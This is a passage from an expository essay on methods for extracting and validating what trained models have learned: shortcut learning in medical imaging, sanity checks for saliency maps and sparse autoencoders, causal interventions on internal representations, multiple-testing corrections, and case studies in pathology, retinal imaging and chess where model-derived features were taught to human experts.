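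Medical images contain many such cues. In 2020 several teams reported that AI could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way and found that they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The training data took positive cases from journal figures and websites and negative cases from a single American hospital, so anything that differed between the sources predicted the diagnosis. One difference was the style of the laterality marker, the letter on an X-ray that shows left or right. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell for the positive image and rose for the negative one. The odds changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of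 the same size.

Testing at new hospitals is the usual safeguard, but it misses some shortcuts. The models could also detect a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray, and these cues carried over from one set of hospitals to the other. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a model that detects sex will do better than chance in both without detecting any disease.

In a later study, AI models predicted from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, according to Dartmouth Health, whose researchers led the study. Nothing in a knee shows either habit. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that people want to assume the software sees what a human with better vision would see. Anyone searching a model for overlooked information will be especially tempted to assume this. Looking harder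 at the images may not help, because networks can exploit cues that are not obvious to people, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out.

Models trained without labels have the same problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that shortcuts are widespread in them, which matters because many other systems reuse their embeddings. In pathology, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared how much cancer type and hospital each account for an image's 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Cancer type accounted for more in only one model, Virchow2. Newer models still have this problem. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) examined how robustness varies between images and found no model that was robust throughout.

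Testing an untrained model and the raw data can help locate the source of a signal. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, fitted probes to models of brain scans to identify the site where each scan was made. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best layer of a model trained on about 41,000 scans scored 0.948. An untrained copy with random weights scored 0.956, and a probe fitted directly to the raw scans, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values, scored 0.95. Without these two controls, the site signal would have looked like a result of training. Adjusting for the age, sex and diagnosis of the people at each site barely changed the result, so most of the signal probably comes from scanners and settings.

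A finding that shows up in the raw data may still be true and useful. Researchers can measure the length of a DNA fragment without a neural network, and that length may be a sign of Alzheimer's. The controls show only how much the trained model contributed to the finding. To rule out a shortcut, researchers have to list what else differs between the groups, such as the hospital, the machine, the season or the people, and compare cases where those things are the same. For the icy junction, that might mean comparing frosty and mild mornings using the same camera at the same hour.

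### Pictures that do not reflect the model

People usually see a finding as a picture or a label, and the method that produced it can add patterns of its own. A well-known test for saliency maps is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the model learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 2018 and found that some widely used methods failed it. The maps from those methods largely traced the edges of objects, which looks convincing because viewers expect the model to respond to objects.

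Plots of embeddings can also mislead, because software has to distort some distances to show points from several hundred dimensions on a flat screen. At most three points can all be the same distance from one another on a page, compared with four in three dimensions and 769 in 768 dimensions. A flat plot of those 769 points will put some pairs closer together than others, and a viewer may mistake those pairs for groups.

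Some popular methods, such as t-SNE, keep near neighbours together but distort longer distances, so the gaps between clusters in a t-SNE plot mean little. With some settings, t-SNE even shows clusters in random noise. Other methods tend to bend any smoothly ordered series into an arch. The U-shaped curve that Goodfire found in its Alzheimer's model may be partly due to this effect, though the order of fragment lengths along it would still be real.

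The remedy is to use the plot for ideas and then measure in the full space. The 2025 pathology paper did both. Its two-dimensional plot showed images clustering by hospital more than by tissue or cancer type, and the count of nearest neighbours, which doesn't rely on the plot, showed the same pattern. Redrawing the plot with other settings, and again with shuffled data, is also worthwhile.

Sparse autoencoders have recently failed a version of the random-weights test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. In many settings, a second language model's descriptions of the features scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. This may be because text already consists of distinct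 pieces, which a random network passes along largely intact. A feature that is active only on the word "ice" is easy to describe, whether or not the model has learned anything about ice.

However, features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as abstract concepts would, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring abstractness as well. They also cite work on chess models in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

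In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model through its features, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the fully trained ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the directions an autoencoder has learned are the model's own, although the rest of each partly random autoencoder was still trained, so its features may still have been meaningful.

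The same team also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, to see how many an autoencoder would recover. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, which is a problem for anyone looking for hazards, since those tend to be rare. It also means that failing to find a feature is poor evidence that it is absent.

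### Information the model does not use

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. In the brain-scan models, for example, scanner differences are present in the raw image, and a network that transforms the image will preserve many of them, along with much other information that its task doesn't require. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns that a model may encode which hospital an image came from without relying on it as a shortcut.

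To find out, researchers have to change the property and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The imaginary driving system from earlier, whose first number tracks wetness, has assigned (0.6, 0.8, 0.3) to a dry-looking road and is slowing down. An engineer can lower the 0.6 to 0.1, the value for a dry road, and let the rest of the system run. If the car no longer slows down, the system was using that number, but if it still does, something else is probably the cause.

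Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, did this with a language-style model that predicts the next turn of a route through Manhattan. They calculated a concept vector *u* for each intersection by subtracting the overall average of the model's internal numbers from their average at that intersection. They then chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. With the model at X, they changed its internal numbers *h* to

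*h* + 1.5 *u*(T) − 1.5 *u*(X)

If the model uses its record of where it is, then after the edit it should make the move that would be right from T. It did so in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the researchers used the directions of random intersections and 0% without the edit.

That last comparison is essential, because any large enough edit will disturb a model. In the same experiment, a linear probe could read the intersection with 98% accuracy, but edits along the probe's directions worked at most 59% of the time. The best direction for reading a property may therefore not be the one the model uses.

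Researchers can also change the input, as with the source tag and the Ferrari. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that adds a chosen disease to a chest X-ray. In every model tested, adding one condition changed the predictions for others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. That effect is harder to justify, but some of the other shifts may be reasonable because diseases do occur together, and the software may also change more of the image than intended.

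Deleting information is harder to interpret than changing it. In an experiment described in the 2026 review, Zhang removed hospital information from the embeddings of UNI, a pathology model. The AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. A classifier can evidently identify disease almost as well without hospital information, but the original classifier may still have used it. Deletion can also remove useful information. When Rahbar deleted the directions that identified the scanning site, a classifier that gives one label per scan performed as well as before, but a model that outlines the parts of the brain got worse.

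### When the model is wrong about the world

A model can use a property consistently and still be wrong about the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with models trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random ones, and none had a map.

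The models did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly every turn they proposed was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. But legal turns are weak evidence of a good map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

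They therefore tested for consistency. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, the same next moves are possible after both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-route model 0.50. The map they reconstructed from the random-route model's directions had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because correct directions with the same rate of random errors gave a much better map.

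When the researchers introduced a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-route model still produced valid routes 74% of the time with a 75% chance of a detour at each turn.

Beckmann and colleagues have since examined the internals of the random-route model and reached a different conclusion. They could read 99.6% of the intersections from its internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy, and could recover most of the streets. The model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position, mostly late in long trips when the destination was still far away, a situation that training had almost never covered. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of trips that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

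So the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the model's outputs was a poor guide to what the model had stored. Their criticism still stands for the shortest-route model, where only 12.7% of intersections passed the same test. Operators should probably worry more about that model, because real systems learn from records that look more like shortest routes than random ones. Those records mostly show competent people acting sensibly and contain few mistakes.

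A second exchange concerned planetary orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model that predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the model's design was at fault. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were neighbours. With continuous coordinates and some noise in training, a similar model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned something like Newton's forces instead.

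The reply works well for physics, but it is less helpful to someone looking for unknown regularities. Liu and colleagues could tell which design had found the right law because Newton had already found it. For a hazard that nobody has described, there is no known answer to compare with, so someone has to go to the junction on a cold morning with a thermometer and a friction tester.

### Flukes

The more features researchers examine, the more will match something by chance. A test at the 5% level passes a useless feature one time in twenty. If a team tests 200 useless features against records of icy mornings, about 10 will pass, and a report that describes only those 10 would look impressive. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of the 200 will pass is about 1 in 28,000.

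One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each feature by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 200 features then needs a *p*-value (the chance that a useless feature would match at least this well) of 0.00025 or less. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it also discards many true ones.

The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with 0.05 × *k*/200. Suppose the four smallest are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.004. Their limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001, so the first three pass and the fourth does not. If no later feature passes either, the team keeps three, whereas Bonferroni would have kept one. On average, no more than about 5% of the features kept will be false. That is usually acceptable for a list of candidates, though perhaps not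 for a list of alarms.

A second test on new data is more convincing. Each of the 10 useless features that passed the first time has a one in twenty chance of passing again, so on average only 0.5 should. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) reports a test of 48,013 possible links between individual neurons in crop-image classifiers and visual properties such as texture, using images that had been set aside. Only 27.4% of the links, or 13,164, held up. Chance alone should produce about 2,400 at the 5% level, so most of those links are probably real.

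A finding can also depend on how researchers divide the data. Rahbar compared trained and untrained brain-scan models on 30 combinations of model, layer and target. With one random division into training and test scans, the trained model was clearly ahead in five combinations. When the results were averaged over 50 divisions, the trained model was clearly ahead in one and the untrained model in nine.

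A correction for multiple testing works only if the team counts everything it tried, including the layers, random seeds and cut-offs that produced no finding. Few teams record all of this. Nor will any correction remove a shortcut, because a shortcut is a real pattern in the data and will pass any number of tests on data from the same source.

### What operators already know

A true finding is of little use to operators who already take it into account. Asking them whether they do is a start, but people often act on cues they cannot describe, and they may say they knew something all along when they did not. Comparing the finding with the judgements they actually made is better.

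Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases that its operators called normal, and knows how each one turned out. A model that had no part in those decisions now goes through the same cases:

| Model's verdict | Cases | Went wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Passed | 940 | 19 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 31 | 3.1% |

The operators had given all 1,000 cases the same verdict, yet the flagged ones went wrong ten times as often as the rest. If the flags were useless, about two of the 60 flagged cases would have gone wrong, but 12 did (20%). The model therefore has information that the operators' verdicts do not contain. With only 60 flagged cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%.

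The operators may have had the information too. "Normal" is a crude verdict, and some of the 12 may be cases that an operator had doubts about but had to put in one box or the other. To check this, the hospital can ask operators for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then fit

log-odds of going wrong = *a* + *b* × (operator's estimate) + *c* × (finding)

The operators' estimate here should also be in log-odds. If *c* is clearly different from zero on new cases, the finding adds something to what the operators believed.

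The finding may still not be what the researchers think it is. The model may have had the patient's age or earlier scans when the operators did not, in which case the hospital should show the operators that information. The model may be flagging patients from a ward where more things go wrong. Or doctors may have followed some patients more closely, for reasons the model could detect, and so found more problems among them.

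The table also doesn't show that the flags would help anyone. The model missed 19 of the 31 bad outcomes, and 48 of its 60 flags were false alarms. Whether the flags are worthwhile depends on how much effort a second look takes and whether it could have prevented the harm. Operators might also ignore the flags or follow them too readily. Huang and colleagues observe that explanations of AI systems have often made a negligible difference to how well people perform a task.

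The answer also depends on whose judgements go into the table. A sign that is new to a trainee may be routine to a specialist, so the judgements should come from the people who will use the display.

*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* includes 38 chest X-rays that radiologists had originally reported as normal, although the patients tested positive for the virus. The model identified 17 of the 38 as COVID-19, while seven radiologists who took part in the study identified between none and two each. The choice of cases favoured the model, since a radiologist had already missed every one of them. But the model wrongly flagged only 3.4% of the patients without the virus, and at that rate it would have picked out about one of the 38 by chance.

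This looks like information that radiologists lack, but the model's AUROC fell from 0.925 on X-rays from its own source to 0.839 and 0.798 on two outside sets. A model that had learned to recognise a particular ward or portable X-ray machine might also have caught the 17. COVID-19 classifiers have relied on shortcuts like these before, so someone should check the 17 for them before teaching radiologists to look for whatever the model found.

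## Three cases followed from the model to the human expert

In pathology, eye imaging and chess, researchers have taken something a model had learned and taught it to experts, who then used it without the model. The pathology project has the best evidence that its finding is true of the world. The eye project tested the most learners, and the chess project tested the most accomplished ones.

### Tumour cells beside fat

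After surgery for stage II colorectal cancer, chemotherapy benefits only a small share of patients and can have serious side effects, so doctors want to know who is at high risk. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, mostly from Google Health and the Medical University of Graz in Austria, trained a model to estimate this risk from microscope slides. They developed it on 3,652 cases of stage II and III cancer. One network found the tumour on each slide, and a second gave the patient a risk score. The second network learned from small patches of the slides and records of who had died of the cancer and when, and the researchers did not specify which tissue features it should use.

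Training adjusted the second network to rank patients correctly. For each patient *i* who died of the cancer, the software calculated

e^(*f*(*i*)) / Σ e^(*f*(*j*))

Here *f* is the risk score, and the sum runs over patient *i* and everyone else still under observation when *i* died. Training maximizes the product of these fractions. Suppose three patients are under observation and one dies. If the network gave all three the same score, the fraction is 1/3. If it gave the patient who died a score of 1 and the others 0, the fraction is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 1), or 0.58.

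The researchers tested the model on 1,239 other cases from the same years and on 738 more recent ones. Its AUROC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 on the first set and 0.69 on the second. Nine features that doctors already record, such as the patient's age and the spread of the tumour to lymph nodes, gave an AUROC of 0.68 on both sets. Adding the model's score raised this to 0.73 and 0.72, so the slides contained some information about survival that the recorded features did not.

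Wulczyn and Liu (2023) recall in *Learning from deep learning* that common interpretability techniques gave no clear insight into what the model had learned. The recorded features explained only 18% of the variance in the model's scores, so it was doing more than rediscovering the stage of the disease. The team then used a separate network, trained to judge whether everyday photographs look alike, to convert 100,000 tumour patches into embeddings, which they sorted into 200 clusters. They calculated the percentage of each patient's tumour that fell into each cluster, then fitted a regression to predict the survival model's score from these percentages. The regression explained 73% of the variance in the first validation set and 80% in the second. Ten of the clusters alone explained 57% and 61%.

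The clusters represent the survival model's scores as groups of pictures that people can look at, but they were not taken from inside the model. The 73% and 80% measure how much of the variance in the scores the clusters explain, so at least a fifth is still unexplained. One of the ten clusters was mostly out-of-focus tissue, which was associated with lower risk scores in the first validation set but not clearly in the second. An automatic list of "important features" would have included this cluster with no note that the tissue was out of focus.

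When the team ran the survival model on single patches from another cluster, the average score was 2.76, while the next highest of the 200 clusters averaged 0.97. Patches in which pathologists had marked tumour cells invading blood or lymph vessels, an established bad sign, averaged 1.03. Pathologists who looked at examples from the cluster, knowing nothing else about it, described small clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to a good deal of fat. The team named it the tumour adipose feature (adipose means fatty). On its own, the amount of this feature in a tumour predicted five-year survival with an AUROC of 0.66 in the first set and 0.68 in the second, nearly as well as the whole model.

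Tumour cells beside fat still predicted survival when Wulczyn and colleagues compared only tumours in the same depth category. They made this comparison because most of the fat near the bowel lies outside its muscular wall, so tumour cells beside fat might mean only that the tumour has grown deep, which pathologists already record. They could not rule out differences in treatment, and every case came from Graz.

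They then ran a small teaching test. Five people studied 50 example patches, practised on 50 more with feedback, and sorted 200 new patches, half of them from the cluster. The two pathologists in the group agreed with the clustering algorithm on 87% and 90.5% of the new patches, and the three colleagues from outside that specialty on 90% to 95.5%. All five were co-authors of the paper, so the results tell us more about whether people can see the feature than about how easily an outsider could learn to recognise it.

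### What pathologists did with it

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the feature at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists with 8 and 12 years' experience of gastrointestinal disease studied and discussed the example patches, then compared their assessments of some local cases until they were using the same standard. Each then examined the glass slides of 258 patients under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They scored the feature as absent, present in one spot, present in several, or widespread.

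They chose the same one of the four scores in 72% of cases, and agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90%. Because it is not widespread in most tumours, two people would often agree on that by chance. The kappa statistic allows for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.69. Published kappas for invasion of lymph and blood vessels, which pathologists report routinely, are only 0.23 to 0.28 on the standard stain.

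The researchers compared survival using hazard ratios, which divide the death rate in one group by the rate in another. In the main planned comparison, patients with the feature in several spots or more had 1.55 times the death rate of the others, after adjustment for stage (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For deaths from the cancer itself, of which there were only 36, the ratio was 1.86, but the interval of 0.95 to 3.62 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

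The finer scores are more informative because they show that all the extra risk was in the widespread group, where the ratio was 1.87 for any death and 2.29 for death from the cancer. Patients with one spot or several did about as well as patients with none. Within two years, 25 of the 63 patients in the widespread group had died, compared with 32 of the other 195. The widespread score still predicted survival after adjustment for age, sex, tumour grade and several other recorded features.

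This resembles the novelty test that compares a finding with what operators already believed, but it uses the hospital's records instead of the pathologists' own estimates. Nobody asked the two pathologists to predict survival with and without the feature, and the study did not examine whether knowing about the feature would have changed anyone's treatment.

### The same sign under a microscope

In 2021, the year the Graz results came out, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a very similar sign they had found by looking at slides. They called it SARIFA, for "stroma areactive invasion front areas". A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, at its advancing edge, at least one tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. Checking for SARIFA requires no special stain. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context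 of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* (Märkl, Reitsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that checking one slide of a colon cancer took 21.6 seconds on average.

Researchers from both groups later compared the two signs in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024), using the patches published with the Graz study. All 25 patches most typical of the machine's cluster met the definition of SARIFA, as did 117 of the 175 patches (67%) from the cluster as a whole. None of the 125 patches from outside it did. In the patches that did not match, a little tissue or inflammation usually separated the tumour from the fat, or only mucus touched the fat.

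SARIFA therefore looks like a stricter version of the machine's feature. Among 138 tumours without SARIFA, 45 still had tumour cells near fat, and those patients did not have significantly worse survival than the rest. If the danger comes from direct contact rather than mere closeness, the clustering algorithm had mixed dangerous tumours with some that only look similar, and the pathologists' definition separates them. But a comparison of 45 patients with 93 could easily miss a modest effect, and overall survival did tend to be worse among the 45.

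The evidence for direct contact has grown since. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) pooled seven groups totalling 5,932 patients and found that SARIFA-positive patients died of colorectal cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). Every study looked back at stored slides, and two of the four authors belong to the Augsburg group that introduced the sign. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), an analysis of more than 4,000 patients, found direct contact more often in tumours that deep-learning models rate as high risk. The evidence is weaker outside the digestive system. For prostate cancer, Mikhaleva, Martynova and colleagues (2026), in *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer*, found one study of 301 patients,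 which showed no significant difference in survival, and they recommend using SARIFA only in research.

The double discovery makes it much less likely that the survival model had merely picked up a peculiarity of the slides in Graz. It also shows that people could find the sign without a network, although pathologists had looked at slides of tumour cells touching fat for decades before some of them connected this contact with survival. The model was one way to find the sign, and perhaps not the most precise one. As of 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue marker first discovered by deep learning that pathologists had adopted in routine practice.

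### Telling sex from the retina

Predicting a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina interested researchers because networks could do it and ophthalmologists could not, although doctors do not need the photograph to find out a patient's sex. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported an AUROC of 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that clinicians built without writing code, which reached 0.93. The paper notes that clinicians knew of no distinct difference between men's and women's retinas. Sex is a convenient test case because most collections of medical images record it.

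Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, set out to find the difference and teach it. In the first of four phases, they trained a network using about 3,300 photographs. They excluded every eye with a disease, in case some diseases were more common in one sex and gave the network a shortcut. On new photographs from its two sources, the network's AUROC was 0.66 and 0.73. A copy trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

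In the second phase, which they call inspiration, the researchers looked at saliency maps and at photographs that software had altered so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. The maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc. Delavari and colleagues used these pictures as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence. They wrote down 14 that someone could check by measurement, such as that the vessels have more branches in men.

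The third phase, exploration, tested the hypotheses on 100 photographs that the network had never processed. Nine went forward. The fourth, verification, retested those nine on another 400 photographs, with a correction for multiple testing, and five held up. In men's eyes:

- the vessels had a greater total length;
- they had more nodes, the points where vessels meet or end;
- they had more branches;
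- they covered more of the upper quarter of the retina on the side of the temple;
- the area around the optic disc was darker.

The last phase was worth having. On the first 100 photographs, men's optic discs were clearly larger, with a *p*-value below 0.0001, and on the next 400 the difference was small and no longer significant. Even the features that survived shrank. The effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each sex, fell from 0.98 to 0.30 for the number of nodes. At 0.30, someone who sees one man's retina and one woman's and always picks the one with more nodes as the man's will be right about 58% of the time. Four of the five features also describe the same vessels, so they are hardly five separate clues. And there is a loose end: by the paper's own figures ten measurements passed the exploration phase, and one of them, how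 much of the macula the vessels cover, is missing from the verification results. (The macula is the central part of the retina.)

### Fifteen minutes of training

The researchers then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person looked at 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, and chose the man's, with no time limit. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation of the features followed by 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown after each. After training, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback.

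| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| 31 non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about the level of guessing. After training, the ophthalmologists got 14 more pairs right out of every 100. The paper gives this gain as *d* = 2.63, which is very large by the usual standards of psychology. Researchers calculate *d* by dividing the gain by the spread in people's scores, which was small here, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points before training and 4.0 after.

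The network's AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 corresponds to getting 66% to 73% of such pairs right. The learners had roughly matched the model that taught them but remained far behind the best models, at 97%. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sexing day-old chicks, which professionals take years to master. Novices did as well as the professionals once someone had pointed out the right feature. On that view, the cue is hard to find but quick to learn.

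The study had no group that practised with feedback but never heard about the vessels. Practising on fifty pairs with the answers shown might teach people something by itself, and the learners scored a little higher than expected from the measured features. Part of the gain may therefore come from cues that nobody described.

### The argument over which features matter

Other researchers had already proposed different answers. In 2020 Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues, working from anatomy rather than a network, measured about 40 properties of retinal photographs and correctly identified the sex of young adults 78% of the time. The women's optic discs were more oval, their main vessels ran closer to the centre of vision, and the area around the disc was greener.

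Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, used a network that was right 82.9% of the time. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's answer changed as the square hid different parts. The area around the disc mattered in 80% of 120 photographs and the centre of the macula in about half. They found no structural difference in the macula. Near the disc, they found a difference in the angle between the main vessels, as Yamashita's group had, but none in colour.

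Each cell in a woman's body switches off one of its two X chromosomes, which might leave a patchwork in the retina. Dieck and colleagues also tested whether the network was using this patchwork to identify female eyes. They dropped the idea because women with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome and so no patchwork, were still classified as female in 33 of 36 photographs.

Delavari and colleagues objected in turn that Yamashita's group had tested all those measurements on one set of photographs without correcting for the number of tests. Their own results support a difference in brightness around the disc, as well as differences in the length and branching of the vessels. They did not measure the angles or the ovality of the disc.

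The three lists contradict one another less than they seem to. Dieck and colleagues think they found no colour difference because they had processed their photographs in a way that evens out colour. A network trained on such photographs will rely on features other than colour. How men's and women's eyes differ is therefore a separate question from which features a particular network uses. Measuring eyes can answer the first question, but answering the second requires editing a feature, such as the number of branches, and running the network again, which Delavari and colleagues did not do.

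Dieck and colleagues also tried teaching people with an online quiz, which explained the vessel angles, gave 50 practice photographs with feedback and then tested them on 50 more. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54%, and the best scored around 70%. Part of the gap between 54% and 66% arises because the quiz showed photographs one at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. On the usual assumptions about such judgements, a person who scores 66% on pairs would score about 61% on single photographs. The rest of the gap may be due to the features taught, or to people taking an online quiz less seriously.

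Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues write in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) that the features behind the networks' predictions remain elusive. Using their own measurements, they identified the sex of people over 40 with 80.4% accuracy, compared with up to 97% for networks. It is also uncertain where the missing signal lies. In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, photographs centred on the optic disc gave the best predictions, but the model built by clinicians did markedly worse on eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) confirmed that women's maculas are thinner, which a flat photograph shows indirectly at best. It found no difference between the sexes in the density of blood flow there, and earlier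 studies of vessel density had conflicting results.

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) used 2,967 photographs, matched for age, ethnicity and severity, to study whether diabetic eye disease takes a different form in men and women. The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women's eyes, and the optic disc and vessels in men's. If this holds up, it might be of practical use to ophthalmologists, because doctors currently don't consider sex when diagnosing the disease, apart from pregnancy.

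### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A model's advantage over pathologists or ophthalmologists may come from a sign that nobody had looked for. In chess, people have looked for good ideas for centuries, so new ones are harder to find. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that top grandmasters lacked, then tried to teach the grandmasters those ideas.

The search began with positions in which the final version of AlphaZero chose a different move from an earlier, weaker version, since these probably call for something it learned late. When AlphaZero considers a move, it looks ahead along many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and some that it rejected, and recorded the network's internal numbers at every step. They then looked for a concept vector *v* that separates the two. In simplified form, the problem is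 to

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ + 1

where *z*⁺ stands for the internal numbers along the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ for those at the same step of a rejected one. The constraint has to hold at every step. As in a sparse autoencoder, keeping the sum ‖*v*‖₁ small leaves most of the entries at zero.

Suppose the internal numbers are (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) for a preferred continuation and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) for a rejected one. The first number differs by 0.5 and the second by 0.1. The vectors (2, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) both meet the constraint, because 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 10 × 0.1 = 1. The method selects (2, 0, 0) because its sum is 2 rather than 10. It selects a few numbers that separate the continuations well over many that separate them weakly.

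A search like this produces far more vectors than anyone could study, and most are of no use to a human player, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The teachability filter used an early version of AlphaZero as a stand-in for the human student. This version did not yet play the right moves in positions where the concept was strongly present. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on others. If it did not improve on the new positions, they dropped the concept. The reasoning is that an idea one network cannot teach another by example is unlikely to be teachable to a person.

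The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with human ones. The researchers ran both sets of games through the network and found the main directions in which the network's internal numbers varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of these directions, using each set's directions separately. They kept a vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately than those from human games. This gives a reasonable estimate of what people know about chess, but it relies on the games they have played, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

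### Thirteen puzzles, then twenty-four

Four grandmasters took part. In the first phase, each tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions chosen to illustrate a few of the concepts. In the second, they studied the same positions along with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The concepts had no names, so the players could learn them only from examples.

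The published scores are percentages, and it helps to turn them back into puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four players improved, which is encouraging. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. If the 104 attempts were independent, a rise from 13 to 24 would happen by chance about one time in 25. But attempts by the same player at the same concept are correlated, so the evidence is weaker than that. It also depends heavily on the first grandmaster. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, which would happen by chance about one time in four.

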